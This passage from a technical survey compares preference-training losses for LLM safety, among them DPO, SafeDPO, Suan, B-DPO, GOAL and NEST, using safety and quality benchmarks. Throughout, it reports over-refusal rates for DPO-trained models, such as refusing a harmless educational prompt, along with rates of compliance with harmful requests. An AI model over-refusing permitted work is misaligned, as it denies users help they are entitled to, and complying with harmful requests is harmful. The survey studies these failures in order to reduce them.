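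The rates therefore probably include refusals of the unsafe prompts. If so, a perfect model would refuse 44.4% of the prompts, and DPO's 45.6% would be 205 refusals, at least five of them mistaken. A lower rate could then mean either fewer mistaken refusals or more harmful answers, so we can't tell from these rates whether DOOR reduced over-refusal.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced SafeDPO, a three-step method that recent safety studies often use as a baseline. It needs pairs of responses in which judges have chosen the more helpful one and labelled each as safe or unsafe.

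1. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
2. If both are unsafe, drop the pair.
3. If the pair now sets a safe response against an unsafe one, train with the loss L = −log σ(β(u+ − u−) − Δ), where Δ is a positive constant. Otherwise, use the DPO loss.

SafeDPO gives both responses the same weight, βσ(Δ − β(u+ − u−)), so it is not decoupled and DPO's three cases still apply. The constant Δ keeps the weights large for longer. DPO's weights start at β/2, but with β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, SafeDPO's weights shrink to that value only after the margin has grown by 20. If the gradients favour a fall in both responses' probabilities, SafeDPO gives that fall more time to develop.

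*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that SafeDPO follows from subtracting a fixed penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. If C exceeds any possible difference in helpfulness, a safe response always has a higher reward than an unsafe one, which justifies the swap. If both responses are unsafe, the best model gives almost no probability to either, so there is little to learn from their order. Dropping such pairs also removes one kind of pair that lowered refusals in the refusal experiment, but SafeDPO keeps pairs of two refusals, which lowered refusals too.

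Kim and colleagues report nearly perfect safety on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs with safety labels. They add in their slides that this strictness comes "at the cost of conservativeness", which Suan aims to avoid.

### How Suan works

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, first chose how they wanted each training step to behave and then worked out the loss that produces it. With m for the margin, log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x), the loss is

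L = −log σ(m + τ) + β[log cosh(u+/2) + log cosh(u−/2)].

The margin term does not involve the reference model. Log cosh is zero at zero, grows quadratically nearby and almost linearly further out, so it penalises any increase or decrease in either likelihood. The main experiments use τ = 1 and β = 0.1.

Let p = σ(−(m + τ)) be the strength of the margin term. The update weights are

a+ = p − β(σ(u+) − ½)

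a− = p + β(σ(u−) − ½).

A positive τ makes p smaller. If both responses are equally likely, p is 0.27 rather than 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is 0.0025. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The rest of each weight pulls the likelihood back to its reference value. If y+ has become less likely, the pull increases a+. If y+ has become more likely, the pull reduces a+ and can make it negative, in which case the loss pushes y+ back down. The loss likewise pushes y− back up if it has fallen too far for its margin. Near the reference value, the pull is about β/4 times the log-ratio, and it never exceeds β/2, or 0.05. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose this limit because the pull from a squared penalty keeps growing and can overwhelm the preference signal.

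Suan distinguishes between the three outcomes that have the same DPO loss of 0.241.

| Outcome | DPO loss | Suan loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0.05 |
| Both fall | 0.241 | 1.01 |
| They separate | 0.241 | 0.51 |
| Both rise | 0.241 | 0.72 |

Separation is the best of the three, but all of them are much worse than leaving the model alone. The pair started with a margin of 2, close to the margin that minimizes Suan's loss. If the two likelihoods could move freely, the loss would be lowest when y+ was 1.8 times more likely than at the start and y− 1.8 times less likely. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin widens. If the model started with a margin of −20, with the unsafe answer far more likely than the safe one, Suan's loss would be lowest when y+ was about 58,000 times more likely and y− less likely by the same factor.

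But the limit on the pull also makes it weak when a pair is badly ranked and p is close to 1. Even at full strength, the pull then changes the weights only to about 1.05 and 0.95. Their ratio is about 1.1, below the 1.2 that the running example requires, so both likelihoods would keep falling until p dropped to about 0.55. Suan therefore can't always prevent a joint fall, though it can reverse one later in training.

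### Testing Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa started from pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in eight families: Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo. They applied supervised fine-tuning to each model on general instructions, then trained it for one pass over PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with safe responses preferred to unsafe ones.

The table shows the appendix scores averaged over all eight models. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, averaged over four benchmarks. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Quality is a judge model's score from 1 to 5, averaged over three benchmarks.

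| Training | Attack success | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Suan has the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but it isn't the safest. DPO had a lower attack success rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and models trained with Suan complied with almost twice as many harmful requests on average. But the Suan models refused less than a third as many harmless prompts as the DPO models on XSTest, and an eighth as many on OR-Bench. IPO models refused about as few harmless prompts as Suan models but complied with more than twice as many harmful requests.

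One of the harmless prompts asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO and SafeDPO versions of Mistral declined, and the Suan version explained the steps.

Suan also preserved general knowledge fairly well. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 59.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 57.7% after Suan and 54.6% after DPO. There were exceptions, such as ARC-Challenge, where Mistral's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 66.8% with Suan, a larger drop than with DPO.

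Cherednichenko and Klypa gave Suan an advantage by choosing its settings partly by its scores on three of the benchmarks in the final comparison, while the baselines used the default settings from their own papers. But they tuned Suan only on Llama, and the pattern held across the other seven models. When they varied β for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama, Suan refused fewer harmless prompts and gave more helpful answers than the other two at every value, so a poor choice of β does not explain DPO's over-refusal.

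SafeDPO's score is more suspicious. A quality of 2.70 means that several models had largely stopped giving useful answers, and the appendix marks some attack success rates as meaningless because the output was too degraded. SafeDPO caused no such collapse in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, where Qwen2-7B scored 71.2% on school mathematics before SafeDPO and 71.5% after it. The Suan experiments used a learning rate at least 40 times as high, although they trained only small adapters on top of the models, which usually calls for a higher rate. SafeDPO may have been unstable in that setting.

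Suan has been compared only with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO. It has not been tested against DPO-Positive, C2-DPO, DOOR, an added likelihood term or any other fix for displacement, so there is no evidence that its particular form is better than theirs. The safety benchmarks consisted mostly of direct harmful requests, and Cherednichenko and Klypa leave robustness to deliberate attacks for later work.

### Safer models with less likely refusals

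For one of the eight models, Gemma-2, Cherednichenko and Klypa plotted the likelihood of preferred responses during training. It fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO, but Suan prevented this by pulling the model towards the reference model. Average attack success on Gemma-2 was 44% after supervised fine-tuning, 16% after Suan and 8% after DPO. DPO therefore produced the safer model even though it made the preferred responses less likely.

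Zhao and colleagues saw something similar. When a harmful answer had already begun, the model trained with DPO assigned lower probability to the refusals in the training data than the original model did. Yet prefilling attacks succeeded less than half as often as before DPO.

These results probably differ from the refusal experiment's because of the pairs used. Both of these studies paired safe answers with unsafe ones, so displacement is more likely to be benign, shifting probability from one refusal to another, than when both answers in a pair are refusals.

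A loss that keeps the probability of y+ from falling can even leave a model less safe than DPO does. The study of balanced DPO trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with unsafe prompts. One of its baselines was CPO, which adds a likelihood term to a margin loss. The table shows the share of risky requests that each model handled safely, averaged over four tests, two of which involved attacks.

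| Training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 57.8% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 83.8% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| CPO | 78.5% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| SafeDPO | 81.5% | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| B-DPO | 88.8% | 79.5% | 80.5% |

CPO did worse than DPO in 11 of the 12 individual comparisons, and on average it left all three models less safe than before training. CPO also lacks a reference model, so the likelihood term may not be the cause. But the result gives reason to doubt that a high likelihood of y+ is a sign of safety.

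The best method in the table, Balanced DPO (B-DPO), multiplies the two log-ratios by different weights. It estimates how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each response, a quantity called mutual information, and weakens the push on the response with the higher value. If I+ and I− are the two estimates, then

a+/a− = (I−/I+)^1.5.

On unsafe prompts, the safe response tended to have the higher value. If I+ is 20% above I−, the ratio is 0.76, which makes the preferred response's likelihood more likely to fall than under DPO. B-DPO therefore improved safety even though, on many of the pairs that matter most, it shifted the weights in the opposite direction from DPO-Positive, DOOR and most other fixes for displacement.

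The unequal weights explain only part of that gain. B-DPO also rescales the loss on each pair to keep the overall strength of the update close to DPO's. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, Qwen scored 84.0% with DPO, 85.3% with the unequal weights alone, 86.6% with the rescaling alone, and 92.0% with both. The sampling error is about two points, so neither part has a clear effect by itself.

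Nguyen and colleagues improved on SafeDPO without decoupling the updates. Their loss, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), keeps a+ and a− equal but gives more influence to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters gave more helpful and less often harmful answers when trained with BSO than with SafeDPO, according to two scoring models. The gain depended on careful tuning, and both scores collapsed when the extra influence was too strong.

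### Why over-refusal needs a different fix

The B-DPO experiments used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal, which can increase substantially. In Suan's results, DPO reduced attack success by a factor of seven but raised refusals on OR-Bench from 2% to 32%.

Likelihood displacement involves two responses to the same prompt, but over-refusal involves different prompts. Let g_r and g_h be the gradients for a refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt. After one training step on a harmful prompt, the log-likelihood of the refusal, minus that of the helpful answer, changes by about

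η⟨g_r − g_h, a+g+ − a−g−⟩.

If this is positive, the model becomes more inclined to refuse the harmless prompt. Changing the ratio of a+ to a− alters the direction of the update but does not remove the overlap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. Making both weights smaller limits this effect, which may be how Suan and IPO kept over-refusal low, since both greatly shrink their updates once the margin is large enough.

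*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* measured this overlap in Llama-2-7B-Chat during supervised safety training. The gradients from harmful prompts closely resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions. They aligned more with refusing harmless prompts that sounded dangerous than with giving the correct helpful answers. Training on harmful prompts can therefore teach a model to refuse harmless ones even when every label is correct.

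The proposed remedy, GOAL, corrects the gradients instead of the loss. It finds the ten strongest directions in the gradients from harmful prompts and removes the components along those directions from the gradients of harmless prompts that look similar. It leaves the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse those prompts. GOAL also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

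The table shows the effect of the gradient correction alone. The first two columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, and the last gives its safety score on harmful prompts.

| Model and training | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard prompts | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it, supervised | 80.9% | 58.1% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B-it, corrected gradients | 89.8% | 66.0% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, supervised | 89.8% | 66.0% | 96% |
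| Llama-2-7B-Chat, corrected gradients | 92.0% | 72.0% | 95% |

Both models answered more harmless prompts with almost no loss of safety. The full method did better, raising Gemma to 92.0% on XSTest and 70.1% on OR-Bench. All of this training was supervised and used 500 examples, including 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. PKU-SafeRLHF was not designed to supply such examples, so part of the over-refusal that the Suan experiments found under DPO may come from the data, in which case no preference loss could fully correct it.

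## When is a new loss unnecessary?

A new loss is unnecessary when training shifts probability from the preferred response to answers that are at least as good. If the probability shifts to worse answers, better training pairs may still fix the problem without a new loss. In safety training, this mostly means pairing safe answers with unsafe ones, so that when one refusal becomes less likely, other refusals tend to become more likely.

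### Why some decline is normal

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues expected some decline because the average log-ratio of the reference model's own responses is the negative of its divergence from the trained model. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model, and training changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first response becomes more likely, but the average log-ratio, weighted by the reference probabilities, is −0.09. The same applies to preferred responses if supervised fine-tuning has fitted the reference model to them.

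Their experiment with Pythia-2.8B on the Reddit summaries fits this account. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, the log-ratios of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell. When they skipped that step, the average log-ratio showed little trend, and the log-ratios of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

The identity holds for every model that differs from its reference, including one that has become worse. It therefore shows that a fall isn't necessarily a fault, but it doesn't rule out harm. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO moves probability from all the training data to "extrapolated responses", which could lead to over-fitting.

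The identity also requires less when both responses in a pair come from the reference model, as they did in the refusal experiment. On fresh samples, the average of u+ + u− is minus twice the divergence, so the pair must lose likelihood on average, but y+ can still gain if y− loses more. The identity therefore did not require the preferred refusals to lose 48 to 59 log units.

### Does a higher likelihood mean better answers?

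In general conversation, the best answers seem to come from models that give preferred responses a moderate likelihood. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They tried six settings for each loss and tracked the likelihood of preferred responses in held-out data. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

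Neither a higher likelihood of y+ nor a larger margin reliably improved the answers. Win probability was usually highest in the middle of the range. A quadratic curve fit the relationship between likelihood and win probability about 25% better than a straight line. Under DPO and IPO, very large margins were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Models that gave preferred responses a lower likelihood used more varied wording across their answers, which seemed to help on new prompts until the wording became too varied. But on two sets of factual questions, models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better. This agrees with the Eurus team's argument that a fall in that likelihood matters more when few answers are correct.

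They also added a likelihood term to DPO, testing four strengths of the term and three values of β. The term had little effect on answer quality where it barely changed the likelihood of y+, and raising that likelihood too far could still make the answers worse.

These results are correlations. The experiments changed the likelihood indirectly, through the loss and its settings, which also affect how far the model moves from its starting point. Many of the data points are successive checkpoints of the same run, so they are not independent. The judge was a reward model, and the best range might differ with another judge.

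Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. One is a drop in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first belongs to the preferred response. Their entropy is 0.92 bits. If the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, entropy rises to 1.57 bits because the probability is spread more evenly. If they become 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, it falls to 0.57 bits because another token now has most of the probability. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as answer quality.

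The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which makes the output more random. This happened under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while the answers got worse.

Both signs could help developers decide when to stop training, but neither can replace a safety test. Entropy falls in the same way whether probability concentrates on a token that begins another refusal or one that begins a harmful answer.

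### Displacement on purpose

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, use likelihood displacement to make a model follow the documents it retrieves. Models often answer from memory even when a document in the prompt contradicts them. The team has the model answer each question twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer given with the document becomes y+ and the other becomes y−. They then train the model on these pairs with DPO, keeping the document in the prompt. A few hundred pairs are enough, and they require no human labels.

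The likelihoods of both responses fall during this training, but the preferred response is imperfect because it still mixes the document with the model's memory. The difference between the two responses is the useful part of the pair. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of what the responses share and leaves an update that shifts the model from its memory towards the document. Probability can therefore move to responses that follow the document more closely than the preferred one does.

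Tang and colleagues checked where the probability went on MemoTrap, a dataset in which the model must give familiar proverbs unusual endings. For example, it must complete "If you want a thing done right, do it" so that the quote ends in "right" instead of the memorised "yourself". After training, the requested endings became more likely and the memorised ones less likely, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. Some negative correlation is expected because the two tokens compete for the same probability, but the changes went in the intended direction, and the probabilities of other tokens barely changed.

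They then strengthened the effect with the loss

L = −log σ(β(u+ − λu−)), with λ above 1.

This is the DPO-Shift loss with a factor λ above 1, so a+/a− is 1/λ and the loss does the opposite of most fixes for displacement. In the running example, setting λ to 1.5 makes the log-likelihood of y+ fall by 3.2 instead of 0.8, and that of y− by 8.7 instead of 4.2. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 increased accuracy from 76.2% to 78.3% on MemoTrap, and from 81.2% to about 82.5% on NQ-Swap, where the documents contain altered answers. The full method improved faithfulness over the original models by an average of 12% for Llama-3 and 27% for Mistral, so most of the benefit came from the preference pairs rather than from raising λ.

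In the DPO-Shift experiments, a factor of only 1.05 made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text. The short training on a few hundred pairs may have protected the SSFO models from this.

Whether this displacement is harmless also depends on the goal. A model scores well on NQ-Swap by repeating what a document says even when it is false, which is useful only if the documents are trustworthy.

In safety training, the same reasoning applies only when a pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer. When both responses are refusals, increasing λ would probably make the damage worse.

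### Is the downward push useful?

The push against y− may help a model generalise, so a loss that weakens it too much could remove part of DPO's benefit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* measured the two pushes separately. The team trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and collected the final models' answers to new prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the inner product between the update from each push and the gradient that would make those answers more likely. A positive inner product means the push moves the model towards those answers.

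The downward push came to have the larger effect late in training only on unfamiliar prompts, which came from HH-RLHF, so the paper links it to DPO's better generalisation. On UltraFeedback prompts, the upward push had the larger effect. However, the final answers may not be good, so movement towards them is not evidence of quality.

The team therefore also removed each push during the phase when it seemed to work against the final answers:

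- To remove the downward push early, they trained the fine-tuned models with only DPO's upward part, for up to 3,000 steps with Pythia and 120 with Qwen.
- To remove the upward push late, they took the ordinary DPO models at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, and continued with only the downward part.

Both ablations lowered the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, so each push seems to limit the other in a useful way. But neither removed the downward push late in training, when it is supposed to help with unfamiliar prompts, so the explanation for DPO's better generalisation is still a hypothesis.

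The same paper tested a schedule that multiplies the upward push by 2(1 − λ) and the downward push by 2λ, with λ rising from 0 towards 1 during training. The ratio a+/a− is then (1 − λ)/λ, which shrinks as λ rises, whereas an added likelihood term makes the ratio grow. For Qwen3-1.7B, several such schedules won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons with the supervised model, against 72.1% for DPO. For Llama3-8B, they won 69.5% to 77.5%, against 67.1% for DPO. GPT-5.5 judged the answers without a correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

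The schedule selected for Qwen uses only the upward push for the first 100 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing the downward push early does harm, unless the harm is temporary.

These experiments concern helpfulness. For safety, the better evidence is that DOOR's penalty on harmful answers cut the success rate of automated attacks by about a third. Lowering the probability of y− is useful for safety because y− is dangerous, but the benefit still depends on which answers gain probability.

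### Better responses in the pairs

Developers can also improve DPO by replacing the training responses and keeping the loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed how the choice of responses affects each training step and proved that a response becomes more likely if it wins more often in the data than the current model predicts. At the start, the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so a response that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes more likely until its predicted chance of winning reaches 70%.

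The formula includes only the response's own gradient, not the effects of other responses. Taken literally, it rules out displacement at the start of training for a response that always wins. When the team took one step on a single pair, y+ became more likely and y− less likely, as predicted, but when they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses. This explanation extends gradient entanglement from a single pair to the whole dataset.

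One step is not enough to rule out entanglement within a pair. In the single-token runs, the probability of Llama's "Yes" also rose at first but fell later.

To test better data, Kim and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They had it write several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the new preferred response. The model trained on these responses beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. They then repeated the process with answers from the improved model, and the second model beat the first in 52.1% of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 58.6%. However, the second model also had an extra round of training, and better examples should help whether or not they reduce displacement.

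Drawing new samples in each round also helps if probability drifts to a bad answer that the original pairs did not contain, because that answer can appear among the new samples and training can then push it down. In a simplified setting where responses are normally distributed numbers, Kim and colleagues prove that repeated rounds bring the model to the target. After t rounds, the remaining error is β/(β + 2tσ²) of the original, where σ² is the initial variance. If β and σ² are both 1, a third of the error remains after one round and about 5% after ten. The proof assumes that every round finds the exact optimum and that the data cover all possible responses.

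On-policy pairs, which come from the model itself, do not prevent displacement on their own. They helped the 13-billion-parameter model in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, but displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, which also used on-policy pairs. Most of the pairs in that experiment contained two refusals.

### Ambiguous pairs without a preference loss

Filtering by CHES score discards pairs of similar responses. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen and colleagues instead try to learn from ambiguous pairs. They call a pair noisy if the reference model's log-likelihoods for the two responses differ by at most 3. They first train with DPO on the remaining "clean" pairs, then apply their comparison method, ComPO, to 100 noisy pairs.

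For each noisy pair, ComPO tries 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's output layer. A change succeeds if it raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. ComPO combines the successful changes with the reverse of the failed ones and keeps only the largest entries of the result. If no more than 20% of the changes succeed, it skips the update. For Mistral-7B, an update affects about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

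The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, clean pairs | Clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71% | 9.41% | 11.66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% | 26.17% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14% | 4.28% | 5.39% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% | 35.79% |

Removing the noisy pairs made little difference by itself, and ComPO improved all four models. But the gains may be smaller than they look, because the 26.17% for Mistral-7B-Instruct matches the best of five runs that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. Those runs averaged 25.02%, less than one percentage point above DPO. The same model's score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, perhaps because its answers became shorter.

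Chen and colleagues also checked likelihoods on one response pair for each of two models. In one run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, y+ became about 3% more likely and y− about 10% less likely. Both likelihoods moved in the intended direction, but the method selects changes by that criterion, so the check provides little evidence about other responses.

Training only the output layer may also contribute to the result. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses, the preferred token can't lose probability if the hidden state is frozen. A useful control would be ordinary DPO on the same noisy pairs with only the output layer trainable.

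ComPO's experiments used only general chat benchmarks, so they don't show whether it improves safety. Its definition of a noisy pair could also miss many pairs of refusals. Two refusals with nearly the same meaning can differ in log-likelihood by far more than the cutoff of 3 if one is longer, and ComPO's first stage would then train on them with plain DPO.

### Natural safe answers

NEST changes the responses in safety data and keeps the DPO loss. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models learn stock refusals easily but also lose them easily. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while its responses to ordinary prompts had no dominant opening. With stock refusals, the two responses in a pair are also likely to be almost the same, so DPO can learn little from them except differences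 in wording.

NEST builds each pair in three steps.

1. The model writes 50 responses to a prompt. One scoring model rates their helpfulness, r, and another rates their harm, c, where a negative value means safe.
2. The preferred response is the safe one with the lowest product r × c. An informative answer with r = 2 and c = −3 scores −6, while a curt refusal with r = −1 and c = −5 scores 5, so the informative answer wins.
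3. The dispreferred response is the most harmful one. If none is harmful, NEST uses a less helpful safe response instead. If none is safe, it drops the prompt.

Drawing many samples addresses a weakness of the refusal experiment, which drew only two responses per prompt. If each response independently had a 95% chance of being a refusal, at least one of 50 responses would be harmful about 92% of the time, compared with 10% for two responses. The fallback in the third step can still pair two refusals, which carries the original risk.

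Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using either the dataset's own pairs or NEST's. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions to see how much safety it retained. The table shows the share of harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Model | DPO, dataset pairs | DPO, NEST pairs | Dataset pairs, after further tuning | NEST pairs, after further tuning |
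|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.06% | 0.19% | 75.40% | 71.28% |
| Alpaca | 66.32% | 58.05% | 86.79% | 84.35% |
| Vicuna | 7.56% | 3.53% | 48.53% | 45.83% |

NEST made Alpaca and Vicuna safer, while Mistral was almost perfectly safe with either set of pairs. On-policy sampling is unlikely to explain Alpaca's gain, because an Alpaca model had also written the dataset's pairs. Selecting more helpful safe answers and more harmful unsafe ones is a better explanation. The comparison does not show whether less displacement also contributed.

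The safer models' answers to ordinary prompts matched reference answers slightly less well. Zhang and colleagues tested over-refusal only for a supervised version of NEST. Models trained with that version refused harmless prompts about as often as models trained on stock refusals.

Ordinary fine-tuning was a larger problem than the choice of pairs. As the last two columns show, it raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers from under 1% to over 70% with both sets. The supervised version of NEST helped more with retention. After further tuning, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 60.6% of requests if it had learned natural responses and 79.8% if it had learned stock refusals. The further tuning used no preference loss, so a better preference loss could help only by making the earlier safety training more durable.
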